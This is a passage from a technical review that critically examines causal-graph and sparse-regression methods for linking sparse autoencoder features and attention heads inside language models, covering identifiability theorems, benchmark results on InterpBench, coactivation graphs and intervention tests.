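With 64 features, the features' scales alone don't determine every arrow's direction, because the regressions also depend on the other features. An easy check would be to standardize each feature, refit the graph, and count how many arrows reverse or disappear. Meherab and colleagues don't report doing this. Dropping the loop penalty lowers their CFS from about 5.7 to 4.2, and they conclude that the penalty helps to recover a plausible causal order. But dropping it changes the matrix they use to calculate the score, so the lower score isn't evidence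 about the order.

### A model with lagged and same-token effects

Song, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Interpretability with Identifiable Temporal-Instantaneous Representation*, take a more ambitious approach. They learn the features and the graph together, and they keep the tokens in order instead of averaging them. In the notation used earlier for lagged SEMs, their model is

$$\mathbf{x}_t = A\mathbf{z}_t, \qquad \mathbf{z}_t = K\mathbf{z}_t + \sum_{\tau}\Phi_\tau\,\mathbf{z}_{t-\tau} + \mathbf{e}_t$$

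Here $\mathbf{x}_t$ is the activation vector of one layer at token *t*, $\mathbf{z}_t$ holds the features, and the columns of *A* are the feature directions. *K* contains effects between features at the same token, and $\Phi_\tau$ contains effects from τ tokens earlier. Training minimises the reconstruction error, along with the absolute values of the errors **e** and of the coefficients in *K* and Φ.

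They prove a theorem about what such data can determine. It assumes that

- the errors are independent of each other and over time, and at most one of them is normally distributed;
- *A* has full column rank, which rules out having more features than the activation vector has dimensions, and the matrix for the longest lag has full rank;
- the process is stable, so a disturbance dies away over later tokens.

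Now take two models that produce the same activations. Under these assumptions their errors must be the same, apart from their order and signs. The rest is much less certain:

$$\hat{A} = AS, \qquad I-\hat{K} = P(I-K)S, \qquad \hat{\Phi}_\tau = P\,\Phi_\tau S$$

*P* only reorders the errors and changes signs, but *S* can be any invertible matrix, so neither the features nor the arrows between them are determined.

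For example, suppose a model has two features, and feature 1 drives feature 2 at the same token with a coefficient of 0.5. We can replace feature 2 with w = z₂ − 0.5z₁, which feature 1 does not drive at that token. The activations stay the same if we add half of feature 2's direction to feature 1's direction. The same step works for any number of features, because setting *S* to (*I* − *K*)⁻¹*P*ᵀ makes $\hat{K}$ zero. Every model with same-token arrows is therefore equivalent to one without them.

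### Sparsity and the triangular matrix

Song and colleagues use sparsity to choose among the equivalent models. They also assume that each feature with outgoing same-token arrows drives at least one feature that no other feature drives. They argue that, under this assumption, fitting the model with a sparsity constraint on *K* determines the features up to order and scale.

The two-feature example seems to contradict this. It meets the condition, since feature 1 is the only cause of feature 2 at the same token, yet the version without the arrow is sparser. The proof rules out cancellation between the columns of *K*, but in the example the arrow cancels against a 1 on the diagonal of *I* − *K*. Penalising the lagged arrows as well may not help. If each feature also depends on its own previous value with a coefficient of 0.5, the coefficients sum to 1.5 in the original model and 1.25 in the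 version without the same-token arrow.

Another kind of sparsity may favour the original features in practice, because the training procedure also keeps only the most active features at each token, and a mixture like z₂ − 0.5z₁ is active whenever either part is. This is a sensible reason to prefer the original features, but the theorem doesn't cover it. An earlier version of the paper by Song and colleagues relied on a different assumption, called sufficient variability. The final version shows that a linear model with same-token arrows can't satisfy it.

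In the fitted models, *K* is strictly lower triangular, so all its arrows must run the same way along the feature numbers. In principle, this still allows any graph without loops, because such a graph can always be numbered this way and the features get their numbers only during training. In practice, a feature's number may depend on the random starting values, and that number determines which way its arrows can point.

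As expected, all eight same-token arrows in the published examples run in one direction, from a higher-numbered feature to a lower-numbered one, whereas the 17 lagged arrows in the same tables run both ways (12 up and 5 down). But by the paper's equation, a lower triangular matrix should allow same-token arrows only from lower to higher numbers, so the tables seem to use the opposite convention and may list cause and effect the wrong way round. Retraining with the feature numbers reversed would show whether any of the same-token directions come from the data.

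### Results on simulated and real text

In a simulation with three features, the method recovered both coefficient matrices almost exactly. This does not quite test the theorem, because the simulation's coefficients violate the stability assumption: they would make the activity grow without limit, although each sequence lasted only two time steps. In larger simulations, with up to 1,024 features and 50 million samples, the recovered features had an average correlation of about 0.9 with the true ones. This is a good result at that size, since an earlier method, IDOL, ran out of memory above 200 features. However, the correlation measures how well the method recovers the features, not the arrows between them.

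Song and colleagues chose texts with an obvious pattern, such as court decisions that begin with "APPEALS" and end with "AFFIRMED". They divided the coefficient between the two matching features by the standard deviation of all the coefficients. With their model, this ratio was 19.95 on legal texts, 8.63 on XML files and 2.66 on emails. With an ordinary SAE followed by a regression, it was below 1 on all three.

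This comparison favours sparse matrices. If one coefficient in 400 is non-zero, and all the non-zero coefficients have the same value, each of them scores 20 regardless of that value. The paper's model penalises non-zero coefficients and the regression apparently does not, so part of the difference comes from the penalty. A lasso regression on the same SAE features would be a fairer baseline.

They also trained the model on activations from Pythia-160M, a small open language model, using 50 million tokens of varied text and lags of up to 20 tokens. Here are some of the arrows they report:

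| Type | From | To | Coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lagged | Official terms ("senate", "military") | Formal verbs ("deny", "order") | 0.99 |
| Lagged | Nationality adjectives ("Japanese") | Nouns that follow them ("brands") | 0.81 |
| Same token | Legal citation with volume number | Citation with volume and series | 0.23 |
| Same token | HTML and localization tags | Key–value pairs and HTML elements | 0.16 |
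| Same token | Month | Full date | 0.02 |

These examples use 3,072 features, but the activation vector has only 768 dimensions, so *A* can't have full column rank and the theorem doesn't apply. The labels also change between examples. Feature 2592 stands for a court's location in one example and for "research", "magazine" and "module" in others, so an arrow into it has no single meaning, even as a description of text.

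The same-token arrows mostly join features that partly measure the same thing. For example, a feature for months and a feature for full dates can both respond to "March" in "March 23, 2000". Song and colleagues observe that strongly linked features tend to be active on very similar prompts.

Word order rules out one direction for the lagged arrows. A feature active on "AFFIRMED" cannot have influenced one active on "APPEALS" earlier in the text. But the earlier feature didn't influence the later one either, since both are in the same layer. The text came from documents people had already written, so "AFFIRMED" appears because a judge affirmed a decision. One could find the same pattern by counting words, without a language model. The arrow means that one feature helps to forecast another in this kind of text.

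In a later blog post, *Understanding Language Models 2*, Xiangchen Song (2026) describes the same-token relations as co-occurrence, exclusion or local coupling, and doesn't regard the examples as a complete mechanistic explanation. Song recommends checking that features recur across training runs before fitting a graph to them, and testing the arrows with interventions afterwards.

### An undirected graph over 131,000 features

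If no arrow within a layer can be right, the graph can be undirected. A 2026 analysis of Gemma 2 27B, an open model from Google, fitted such a graph to the roughly 131,000 features of an SAE at layer 10. It used *nodewise lasso*, which regresses each feature on the others with a lasso penalty and treats those with non-zero coefficients as its neighbours. In an ordinary regression on all the other variables, a coefficient is zero exactly when the corresponding partial correlation is zero, so the nodewise lasso graph approximates a map of partial correlations.

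Regressing each feature on all the others would take too much computation, so a first step kept only the features most strongly correlated with it as predictors. An edge between features A and B then had to appear in both regressions, from A to B and from B to A. The procedure ran on 30 random samples of web text. Each run had a control that shuffled the values of each feature separately to destroy any dependence between features.

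| Edge appears in at least | Edges found | Expected from shuffled data | Estimated share of false edges |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 sample | 204,609 | 196,273 | 96% |
| 2 samples | 57,047 | 1,981 | 3.5% |
| 3 samples | 31,429 | 110 | 0.35% |
| 5 samples | 15,165 | 1 | under 0.01% |
| 30 samples | 302 | 0 | 0% |

Almost all the edges from a single sample could be due to chance, but requiring an edge to repeat just once removes most of the false ones. The 57,047 edges that remain join about one pair of features in 150,000. The false-discovery rate of 3.5% counts only edges that arise by chance, because shuffling the data removes all dependence, including that due to co-occurrence and shared causes. An edge that beats the control therefore reflects some dependence, but the control doesn't identify what produced it.

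Only 302 edges, among 227 features, appeared in all 30 samples. Many joined near-duplicate features with very similar directions. Others linked features into small groups with a clear theme, such as possessive pronouns, forms of "to be", or "has been" followed by particular words. The largest group, with 98 features, was less coherent and included clusters of code, legal language and technical jargon. The strength of an edge was only weakly related to how similar its two features' directions were, so duplication explains only some of the edges.

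Lasso chooses almost arbitrarily between nearly identical features, so it may link a third feature to one of them in some samples and to the other in the rest, making a real dependence look unstable. Each SAE feature is also zero on most tokens, so its activations are far from normally distributed, and a partial correlation of zero doesn't establish independence. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (2026) instead records only whether each feature is active and fits an Ising model, a standard model for networks of on–off variables. The paper uses the resulting undirected graph to find groups of features that together represent one concept.

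### Reading an edge within a layer

Within a layer, there are three likely explanations for an edge.

| Explanation | Example | What would support it |
|---|---|---|
| The concepts occur together in text | "Appeals" and "affirmed" | The edge weakens on texts where the concepts occur separately |
| An earlier feature feeds both | Two features that respond to French text | The edge weakens when one controls for features from earlier layers |
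| The features overlap or duplicate each other | Month and full date | Their encoder weights or directions are similar |

They can all apply to the same pair of features. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso write that concepts that co-occur in data tend to "co-fire" in the network, and an earlier feature may well produce this co-firing. The sign of an edge can also mislead. In *feature absorption*, a narrow feature replaces a broad one on some of the inputs where the broad one should be active, so that "dog" is inactive on exactly the texts where "golden retriever" is active. The edge between the two features may then be negative, although every golden retriever is a dog.

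Such edges are useful for organising a dictionary. *Domain-Filtered Knowledge Graphs from Sparse Autoencoder Features* (2026) points out that a single sentence can activate thousands of features across the residual stream, so inspecting them one by one explains little. A graph can group related features into neighbourhoods that a person can read, and reveal near-duplicates that researchers should merge before fitting a graph across layers. On texts similar to those used to fit the graph, an edge also helps to predict which features will be active together.

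These uses don't require the edges to have directions, and none of them involves changing an activation. The graph is a poor guide for steering a model by raising a feature. *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* (2026) makes a similar point about scores that rank features by their activations, since a stronger association need not mean a larger effect from an intervention. A graph of layer 10 also leaves out the later layers, where any effect of raising "appeals" at layer 10 will appear.

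## Directed graphs fitted across layers

An arrow between layers can represent a real effect, because a feature in layer 8 can affect one in layer 9. Several methods therefore take the direction of every arrow from the layer order and use the data only to decide which arrows exist. A common cause omitted from the graph can still produce a false arrow that follows the layer order, so the main question about these graphs is how many of their arrows are real.

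### CircuitLasso

Yin and colleagues call their method CircuitLasso. They record activations at *L* places in a network, such as the output of each attention layer and each feed-forward network, and stack them in the order in which the network computes them. They then minimise

$$\|H - A^{\mathsf{T}}H\|_F^2 + \lambda\|A\|_1$$

*H* has a row for each component and a column for each prompt. The entry $A_{ij}$ is the coefficient on the arrow from component *i* to component *j*, so *A* is laid out like the transpose of the earlier matrix *K*. If each place has *d* components, *A* consists of blocks of size *d* × *d*, one for each ordered pair of places. Yin and colleagues fix every block at zero except those that run forward. With three places this gives

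$$A = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & A_{12} & A_{13} \\ 0 & 0 & A_{23} \\ 0 & 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix}$$

The components at the third place may depend on those at the first and second, but not the reverse. This ordering rules out loops, so the problem splits into a separate lasso regression for each place, and the software needs no loop penalty like the one in NOTEARS.

For SAE features even this is too large. The 12 layers of GPT-2 Small make 66 pairs, and with 32,768 features per layer the full matrix would have about 71 billion free coefficients. Yin and colleagues therefore fit each pair of layers on its own:

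$$\hat{A}_{i,j} = \arg\min_{A_{i,j}} \|Z_j - A_{i,j}^{\mathsf{T}}Z_i\|_F^2 + \lambda\|A_{i,j}\|_1$$

Here $Z_i$ holds the features of the earlier layer and $Z_j$ those of the later one, so a coefficient can include indirect influence. In the earlier chain A → B → C, with paths of 0.6 and 0.5, a joint regression of C on A and B gives A a coefficient of zero. A regression of C on A alone gives 0.30, because it includes the influence that passes through B. In the same way, a regression of layer 6 on layer 4 includes influence that passes through layer 5. The published GPT-2 graphs use only consecutive layers, which would avoid this problem if the features of each layer captured everything that the residual stream carries forward, but they miss the information in the part that the SAE fails to reconstruct.

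Before fitting, Yin and colleagues scale every predictor to the same size so that the penalty doesn't favour features with large activations. After fitting, they convert the coefficients back to the original units and rank features by them. Doubling a feature's activations would therefore halve its coefficient and lower its rank, even though the network had not changed.

### What the fitted coefficients claim

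Yin and colleagues call the linear model a "surrogate" for the network's nonlinear computation. They don't appeal to identifiability theorems for the coefficients, because the residuals are linearization errors instead of independent noise and the model omits some causes. They also warn against reading the coefficients as exact causal effects. They want to find the "dependency skeleton", meaning which components influence which others.

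They conclude that the skeleton is a conservative map of the strongest dependencies, for two reasons. A real nonlinear dependency will nearly always leave a non-zero linear coefficient, and the lasso removes weak dependencies, whether they come from omitted causes or small real effects.

The first reason justifies only reading a missing arrow as a missing influence, and even that has exceptions (if B is the absolute value of a symmetric A, the slope is zero). A real influence usually produces a coefficient, but so does a common cause that the model leaves out, so an arrow may not reflect a real influence. The second reason helps only when the false dependency is weak. In the earlier example where U drove both A and B, the false slope was 0.5, and a penalty that removed it would remove many real influences too. Calling the model a surrogate is a fair way to avoid claiming that the sizes of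 the coefficients are accurate, but it doesn't justify reading the arrows as influences, because "which components influence which others" is still a causal claim.

A regression can badly mispredict the effect of an intervention. *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* regressed a language model's answer on the activation of one SAE feature and used the slope to predict the effect of setting that feature to zero. Among ablations that had any effect, the prediction had the right sign in only 17–35% of cases. This is worse than guessing, probably in part because the regression used only the last token and so predicted no change for features active elsewhere in the prompt. CircuitLasso uses many features at once and averages over all tokens, so its error rate could be quite different. But the paper also proves a general result that applies to CircuitLasso. If an intervention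 moves the activations in a direction in which ordinary prompts never vary, no statistic computed from those prompts can determine the effect.

### Seventeen transformers with known circuits

Yin and colleagues needed networks with known connections to test CircuitLasso. Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024) provide 86 small transformers for this purpose in *InterpBench*. To build each one, they start with a simple program and assign each of its steps to particular attention heads or feed-forward networks. During training, they replace the activation of an assigned component with its value on another input, and penalise the transformer unless its output changes as the program's output would. They also replace the activations of unassigned components in this way, and penalise any change in the output. Each trained transformer therefore has a known *circuit*, the set of components and connections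 that carry out the task.

Yin and colleagues compared CircuitLasso with *edge attribution patching* (EAP) and a refinement called EAP-ig on the 16 main synthetic cases and one language task, *indirect object identification* (IOI). EAP and EAP-ig use gradients to estimate how replacing an activation would change the output. In IOI, the model has to complete a sentence such as "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to" with "Mary".

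They scored each method by its *structural Hamming distance* (SHD), the number of arrows one would have to add or remove to turn the fitted graph into the true one, so a lower score is better.

| Method | Mean SHD, all 17 tasks | Seconds per task | Missed arrows, 16 synthetic cases | False arrows, 16 synthetic cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CircuitLasso | 3.16 | 16 | 1.90 | 0.44 |
| EAP-ig | 2.98 | 49 | 1.65 | 0.54 |
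| EAP | 3.61 | 34 | 2.23 | 0.85 |
| A graph with no arrows | – | – | 3.31 | 0 |

A nonlinear version of CircuitLasso reached 2.84 but took 3.7 times as long as the linear one. Yin and colleagues conclude that CircuitLasso is as accurate as the other methods and more efficient, which is a fair summary of how these methods compare. CircuitLasso matched EAP-ig exactly on 11 of the 16 synthetic cases and was never more than one arrow worse.

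The last row of the table, which isn't from the paper, shows the score for a program that never draws an arrow. The true circuits in the synthetic cases have two to eight arrows, 3.31 on average, so this program's average SHD is 3.31. CircuitLasso's was about 2.35, which is better by about one arrow per case, but in five of the 16 cases it did no better than the empty graph. About 81% of its errors were missed arrows, and its average recall was 40%. Nine of the circuits had just two arrows. CircuitLasso found one of the two arrows in seven of these circuits and neither in the other two.

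Plain EAP, the weakest method on the synthetic cases, did better than CircuitLasso and EAP-ig on the language task. The published averages imply an SHD of about 12 for plain EAP and about 16 for each of the other two. This is the only one of the 17 tasks that involves language, and one task can't establish a ranking. The network is still tiny, with six layers of four heads each and a residual vector of 64 numbers. Gupta and colleagues trained it to follow a simplified version of a circuit that other researchers had found in GPT-2 Small.

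### Small test circuits and large models

The rate of false arrows is the benchmark result that would be most useful to carry over to large models, but it carries over worst. According to Gupta and colleagues, their training makes the components outside the circuit constant on the task's inputs. A component that never varies has no covariance with anything, so a regression can't produce an arrow from it. In GPT-2, by contrast, thousands of features vary with the text, and many correlate with a given later feature without affecting it. The benchmark mostly lacks components like these, so almost any sparse regression should produce few false arrows there.

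The data were also favourable to CircuitLasso. EAP needs pairs of prompts, one ordinary and one altered so that the answer changes. Yin and colleagues pooled both kinds for CircuitLasso to give every method the same inputs. The information that the task depends on therefore varied by design, which it does not when activations are collected on ordinary text.

The missed arrows are more informative. Gupta and colleagues describe the benchmark as a worst-case test, meaning that a method which can't find the circuit in these small, single-purpose networks won't give faithful results in a large model. (Failure was also more informative than success in the fMRI simulations, for the same reason.) By that standard, CircuitLasso's recall of 40% is a poor sign, and EAP-ig's 49% isn't much better.

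The choice of comparison methods also matters. Gupta and colleagues found that gradients in these networks were very small, which may be why plain EAP did badly in their evaluation. The strongest methods there were EAP-ig and ACDC, which removes connections one at a time and measures the effect, but Yin and colleagues didn't include ACDC. Gupta and colleagues also left out SAEs because the networks have too few features, so none of these scores measures how well CircuitLasso connects SAE features, the use Yin and colleagues designed it for.

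### Eating, hunger and "-self" in GPT-2

As a case study of that use, they took the 8,551 training sentences of CoLA, a collection of example sentences from linguistics publications, each labelled grammatical or ungrammatical. They fitted a sparse linear model to predict the label from GPT-2 Small's last-layer features. Then they picked features with large coefficients and followed the strongest arrows backwards, one layer at a time.

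They interpreted the features by hand. For example, one last-layer feature has an activation of 1.35 on "himself" in "He said that himself was hungry" and drops to zero if one replaces the word with "him". Features for words ending in "-self" appear in each of layers 8 to 12, with arrows from one to the next. This is plausible, since the residual stream would carry such information forward. Other arrows are stranger:

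| From | To |
|---|---|
| Eating (layer 8) | Hunger or thirst (layer 9) |
| Hunger or thirst (layer 9) | Eating (layer 10) |
| Hunger or thirst (layer 11) | "-self" (layer 12) |

Yin and colleagues regard the second arrow, from hunger to eating, as causal, because people eat when they are hungry. They call the first "anti-causal" and attribute it to their assumption that arrows follow the order of computation. But that assumption also set the second arrow's direction, so the method could not have reversed either one. If the two topics tend to occur in the same sentences and both have features in several layers, the regressions may well produce arrows in both directions, and a reader could use them to support either theory about which comes first.

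The hunger feature in layer 8, if there is one, would fully account for the correlation between eating in layer 8 and hunger in layer 9 only if it measured hunger perfectly. When a recorded cause contains noise, as the earlier table of noisy records showed, the regression moves some of that cause's weight to whatever correlates with it, and eating is an obvious candidate.

The arrow from hunger to "-self" is spurious, as Yin and colleagues say. They suspect that the two concepts often occur together in the data, as they do in the sentence about himself being hungry. The word order in that sentence is a stronger reason to reject the arrow. "Himself" comes before "hungry", so a hunger feature active on "hungry" cannot have affected the activation on "himself". The regression does not account for this because averaging over a sentence discards word order.

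Averaging also makes a feature's value depend on sentence length. The "-self" feature averages 0.31 over the five token positions of "Kiss himself" and 0.17 over the eight positions of the longer sentence, although its peak values in the two sentences are close (1.53 and 1.35).

It isn't possible to say how common such arrows are, because Yin and colleagues set no threshold on the coefficients for the published graph and chose its paths for being interpretable. The last step, from features to verdicts, is also weak. Their chosen model classifies 95.7% of the training sentences correctly but only 72.8% of the test sentences. A penalty that shrinks the coefficients almost to nothing still gives 69.1%, apparently because most CoLA sentences are grammatical. The verdicts come from linguists and GPT-2 never produces one, so these final arrows describe what one can predict from GPT-2's features.

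When Yin and colleagues ablated features in GPT-2, their circuits did about as well as those from SHIFT, an intervention-based method. They also ablated single arrows, but only by setting coefficients to zero in the fitted linear model. Like the Causal Fidelity Score, this test assumes that the arrows are correct.

For their most practical result, Yin and colleagues trained a classifier on SAE features from one layer of Gemma-2-9B to predict people's professions from short biographies in which profession and gender were confounded. They then removed the features related to gender and retrained the classifier. Accuracy on balanced data was 96.9%, compared with 96.0% for SHIFT, and the computation took about two minutes instead of 18. This is a good reason to choose features with sparse regression, but it doesn't support the graphs, because the regression runs from a single layer straight to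 the label. They don't present the result as a test of multilayer circuits.

### Features that persist from layer to layer

Many strong links between adjacent layers connect a feature to a later version of itself. *Evolution of SAE Features Across Layers in LLMs* (Balcells, Lerner et al., 2024) computed correlations between features in adjacent layers of GPT-2 Small over 10 million tokens. In one chain of panic-related features running through the first six layers, each feature has a correlation of at least 0.96 with the next.

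How often features persist from one layer to the next depends on what counts as the same feature. With a threshold of 0.95, Balcells and colleagues found that more than half of the features at each layer had no counterpart in the next, rising to about 80% in the later layers. *Analyze Feature Flow to Enhance Interpretation and Steering in Language Models* (2025) cites work that found that most residual-stream features change relatively little between layers. An arrow between two versions of a feature is probably right but not very informative, since the network may simply have left the information in the stream.

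Other links look more like computation. Balcells and colleagues define the *necessity* of an earlier feature for a later one as the fraction of tokens activating the later feature that also activate the earlier one. Two layer-1 features each have a necessity of at least 0.999 for a layer-2 Estonia feature. One responds to places in the Baltic region and the other to names, especially Estonian ones. These figures are consistent with an AND gate, in which the later feature needs both inputs, but they don't establish one. A feature that was active on every token would have a necessity of 1 for every later feature, and two features that both respond whenever Estonia comes up would produce the same figures even if the network used only one of them.

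Balcells and colleagues checked their graph by setting earlier features to zero and measuring the change in later ones. The correlations were only weakly related to these effects. Balcells and colleagues conclude that the graph often points to causal relationships but that readers should treat it as primarily correlational.

Features can also be trained so that they are easy to connect. In *Sparse-to-Sparse Feature Learning for Cross-Layer Analysis and Steering*, Kaneko, Niwa and Baldwin (2026) train each layer's features to predict those of the next layer, starting from the output and working backwards. Across eight language models, this concentrated each feature's links on fewer targets than other training methods did. Kaneko and colleagues acknowledge that this measure overlaps with the training objective, so more concentrated links are not independent evidence about the network. They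 compute the links from the weights alone, and describe them as potential linear coupling that may not match the exact causal contribution on any given input.

### Coactivation graphs

Deng, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Feature Coactivation Reveals Causal Semantic Modules in Large Language Models*, build a graph from a single prompt. One of their prompts names the capitals of three countries and ends with "The capital city of China is". They run it through Google's Gemma 2 2B and keep every SAE feature that is among the five most active in its layer for at least one token. They draw an arrow from a feature in one layer to a feature in the next if the two features' activations have a correlation above 0.9 across the prompt's tokens. After discarding features active on more than 1% of tokens in a large body of text, they divide the graph into connected components.

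Some components match a concept such as China, and others match a relation such as "capital city". To test them, Deng and colleagues set the features in one component to zero, amplify those in another, and see whether the answer changes accordingly. For instance, replacing the China component with the Nigeria component should turn "Beijing" into "Abuja". The table gives the average success rates:

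| Task | Change the concept | Change the relation | Change both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facts about countries | 96% | 93% | 90% |
| Translating words | 75% | 98% | 64% |
| Transforming verbs | 48% | 23% | 19% |

The results for countries and translation are impressive, particularly since the prompts were not the ones used to build the graphs. The method mostly failed for verbs. When Deng and colleagues changed only the relation, they never got the model to switch to a synonym, an antonym or a past tense.

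These experiments change whole components, so they are evidence that the features in a component jointly carry a concept, but they don't test the arrows inside it. Deng and colleagues ignore the arrowheads when they divide the graph, so reversing every arrow would give the same components and success rates.

A correlation above 0.9 is also easy to reach in one short prompt. Suppose that three features in layer 5 and four in layer 6 are active only on the token "China". Any two of them have a correlation of exactly 1, whatever their values on that token, because both are zero everywhere else. The graph will contain all 12 possible arrows between the two sets, even if only one, or none, reflects an influence. An arrow may mean only that both features respond to the same word. A useful control would be to steer with all the features that are active mainly on "China", without computing correlations.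 If that worked just as well, the arrows would be unnecessary for steering.

Deng and colleagues compared the components with single features. For facts about countries, the feature with the largest effect had success rates of 83%, 83% and 75% on its own, compared with 96%, 93% and 90% for the full components. The full components are clearly better, but one feature accounts for most of their success, so a component may contain many features that have little effect.

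They also chose the components by hand, differently for each task. For the country facts, they ablated each component and kept those whose removal changed the predictions in the most fitting way. For the other two tasks, they combined several components. Selecting components by their effects is sensible if the aim is to control a model, but the success rates then describe the best groups that people could assemble from the graph, and a typical component might do much worse.

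### Attention heads, by activity and by weights

In a transformer, researchers can also compare correlations in activity with the weights that would have to produce any direct influence. Li and colleagues do this for attention heads in *Transformer Connectomics*, with methods from brain imaging. They measure *structural connectivity*, their counterpart of nerve fibres, by how strongly an earlier head A writes in directions that a later head B reads:

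$$\|W^A_{OV}W^B_{QK}\|_F + \|W^A_{OV}(W^B_{QK})^{\mathsf{T}}\|_F + \|W^A_{OV}W^B_{OV}\|_F$$

The matrix $W_{OV}$ turns what a head reads from the residual stream into what it writes back, and $W_{QK}$ determines which positions it attends to. The three terms cover the ways A can affect B, by changing what B looks for, what it finds at each position, and what it copies. The norm is the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries.

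Functional connectivity between two heads is the correlation, across tokens, between the lengths of their output vectors, after correcting for the length of the residual vector. This correlation has no direction, but when the heads are in different layers, the layer order gives it one. *Structure–function coupling* is the correlation between the weight-based and functional measures across all pairs of heads in different layers. It would be close to 1 if the pairs with strong weights were also the pairs with correlated activity.

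| Model | Overall | Early layers | Middle layers | Late layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.075 | 0.173 | 0.104 | 0.011 |
| GPT-2 Small | −0.03 | not given | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Pythia-160M | 0.00 | 0.40 | not given | −0.07 |

In Llama, a coupling of 0.075 means that the weight-based measure accounts for about 0.6% of the variation in activity correlations. The highest value, 0.40 in the early layers of Pythia, corresponds to 16%. GPT-2 Small has an overall value near zero despite moderate coupling in its middle and late layers. These results are compatible if the value for each third of the layers includes only pairs of heads within that third, because 48 of the 66 pairs of layers in a 12-layer model span different thirds and count only toward the overall value.

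Drawing an arrow between every two heads with strongly correlated activity would therefore produce a graph almost unrelated to this measure of their connections. Shared input gives good reason to think that many of the correlations are misleading, but the weight measure is also imperfect. Li and colleagues point out that it describes a capacity for influence, which the network may not use on a given input. It also grows with the overall size of a head's weights, so a head with large weights will appear to have strong connections to many others. The correlations use only the length of each head's output and ignore its direction, which determines whether another head can read it. The analysis also leaves out the feed-forward networks, through which one head can affect another indirectly.

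The groups of heads found in the data match earlier findings better than the individual links do. Earlier researchers had used interventions to identify 26 heads in GPT-2 Small that take part in the IOI task, and sorted them into seven classes by role. Li and colleagues divided all 144 heads into communities by their activity on ordinary text and compared these with the seven classes using normalized mutual information, which is 0 if the communities are unrelated to the classes and 1 if the two match perfectly. The score was 0.37 for the corrected correlations and 0.41 for the uncorrected ones. A copy of the network with random weights scored 0.05, and shuffling the class labels gave about 0.17.

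So activity on ordinary text contains information about the roles of these heads, though part of it may only reflect depth. Heads in the same class mostly lie in the same or neighbouring layers, and heads in one layer correlate because they read the same stream. The shuffled labels don't control for this. A second score, *purity*, measures how far each class falls within a single community. It reached 0.81–0.85, but it is less useful because the random network already scored 0.70, and putting all the heads in one large community would give a perfect 1.

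Li and colleagues present the method as a source of hypotheses to test with interventions. That seems right for groups of heads. But for arrows between particular heads, the low coupling suggests that most hypotheses based on activity alone would need support from the weights before they were worth testing.

Other researchers have borrowed a brain-imaging method that groups neurons without assigning directions, which their applications don't need. *Brain-Inspired Exploration of Functional Networks and Key Neurons in Large Language Models* (Liu, Gao and colleagues, 2025) applies independent component analysis to neuron activations in GPT-2, Qwen2.5-3B and ChatGLM3-6B. LiNGAM uses the same technique, then matches each independent source to one variable to obtain its arrows. Liu and colleagues skip that step and treat each component as a set of neurons that tend to be active together. Masking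 certain sets, typically with fewer than 2% of the neurons, significantly impaired the models. *FNF* (Liu, Ning and colleagues, 2026) uses similar components to check whether one model derives from another, by comparing how the components of both respond to the same texts.

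## Checking fitted paths against interventions and weights

A researcher who has fitted an arrow from feature A to feature B can test it by setting A to a new value and checking whether B changes. This test can distinguish models that imply the same covariances, because setting a variable removes every arrow into it. In the equation **y** = *K***y** + **e**, setting A replaces A's row of *K* with zeros and A's error with the chosen value. The equations for the other variables stay the same.

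The models y = 2x + e and x = 0.4y + e′ imply the same covariance matrix. Suppose we give y random values that don't depend on anything else. In the first model, this cuts the only arrow, so x and y become uncorrelated. In the second, the arrow from y to x remains, and x still changes by 0.4 for each unit change in y.

The cut also removes confounding. In the earlier example, where U drove both A and B, setting A at random would reduce the misleading slope of 0.5 to zero, even if nobody had recorded U.

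### How many experiments a graph needs

An experiment that randomises some of the variables reveals the direction of every connection between a randomised variable and one left alone. The connection disappears if it pointed into the randomised variable and otherwise remains. *On the Number of Experiments Sufficient and in the Worst Case Necessary* (Eberhardt, Glymour and Scheines, 2012) proves that log₂(*N*) + 1 experiments are enough for *N* variables, and that some graphs need that many. The result allows any number of variables to be randomised at once, and assumes no hidden variables, no selection bias and no feedback.

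The number of experiments grows only logarithmically because the variables can be labelled in binary. With eight variables, labelled 000 to 111, the first experiment randomises those whose first digit is 1, the second those whose second digit is 1, and the third those whose third digit is 1. Any two labels differ in at least one digit, so for every pair, some experiment randomises one variable and not the other. The fourth experiment can be ordinary observation, which establishes which pairs are connected at all. Randomising one variable at a time could take seven experiments. For 32,768 variables, the binary scheme takes 16 experiments, while randomising one at a time could take 32,767.

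Researchers can often manage with fewer interventions if they start from a partly directed graph. Hauser and Bühlmann (2011), in *Characterization and Greedy Learning of Interventional Markov Equivalence Classes*, describe approaches that estimate this graph from observations and then use interventions to orient the remaining lines. How much an intervention helps depends on its target. If the true graph is A → B → C, randomising B settles the direction of both arrows, because C responds and A doesn't. Randomising C settles only the arrow from B to C, because neither A nor B responds and the line between them could still point either way.

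In a transformer, the order of computation already gives the directions, so interventions are needed only to find out which connections exist and how strong they are. Designs that need fewer experiments because they randomise many variables at once are also less attractive there, since randomising half of a layer's features together would produce activations that no text produces.

### What each network test measures

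Different tests on networks measure different quantities, only some of which correspond to a path coefficient. Take the earlier three-variable model, with paths of 0.6 from A to B, 0.36 from B to C and 0.23 from A to C. The *direct effect* of A on C is 0.23. The *total effect* also includes the route through B, so it is 0.23 + 0.6 × 0.36, or about 0.45.

Ablation measures a total effect. If A has the value *a* on some prompt, setting it to zero lowers C by 0.45*a*. For an SAE feature, researchers usually subtract the feature's activation times its direction from the residual vector, then run the remaining layers. This subtraction keeps the part of the vector that the SAE can't reconstruct. The result applies to one prompt. The average over many prompts is proportional to the feature's average activation, so a feature with a small coefficient can have a large average ablation effect just because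 it is often active.

*Activation patching* replaces a value with the one it has on a different prompt. Marks and colleagues write the effect on an output measure *m*, such as the preference for "are" over "is", as

$$\mathrm{IE} = m\big(x_{\text{clean}} \mid \mathrm{do}(a = a_{\text{patch}})\big) - m(x_{\text{clean}})$$

where "do" marks a value set from outside. This is again a total effect, for one pair of prompts. In a linear model it equals the total effect per unit times the difference between the two values.

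To isolate a single path, researchers have to stop the influence from travelling by other routes. Marks and colleagues set an earlier node *u* to its patched value, hold every node between *u* and a later node *d* at its original value, and compute what *d* becomes:

$$d^{*} = d\big(x_{\text{clean}} \mid \mathrm{do}(u = u_{\text{patch}},\; M = M_{\text{clean}})\big)$$

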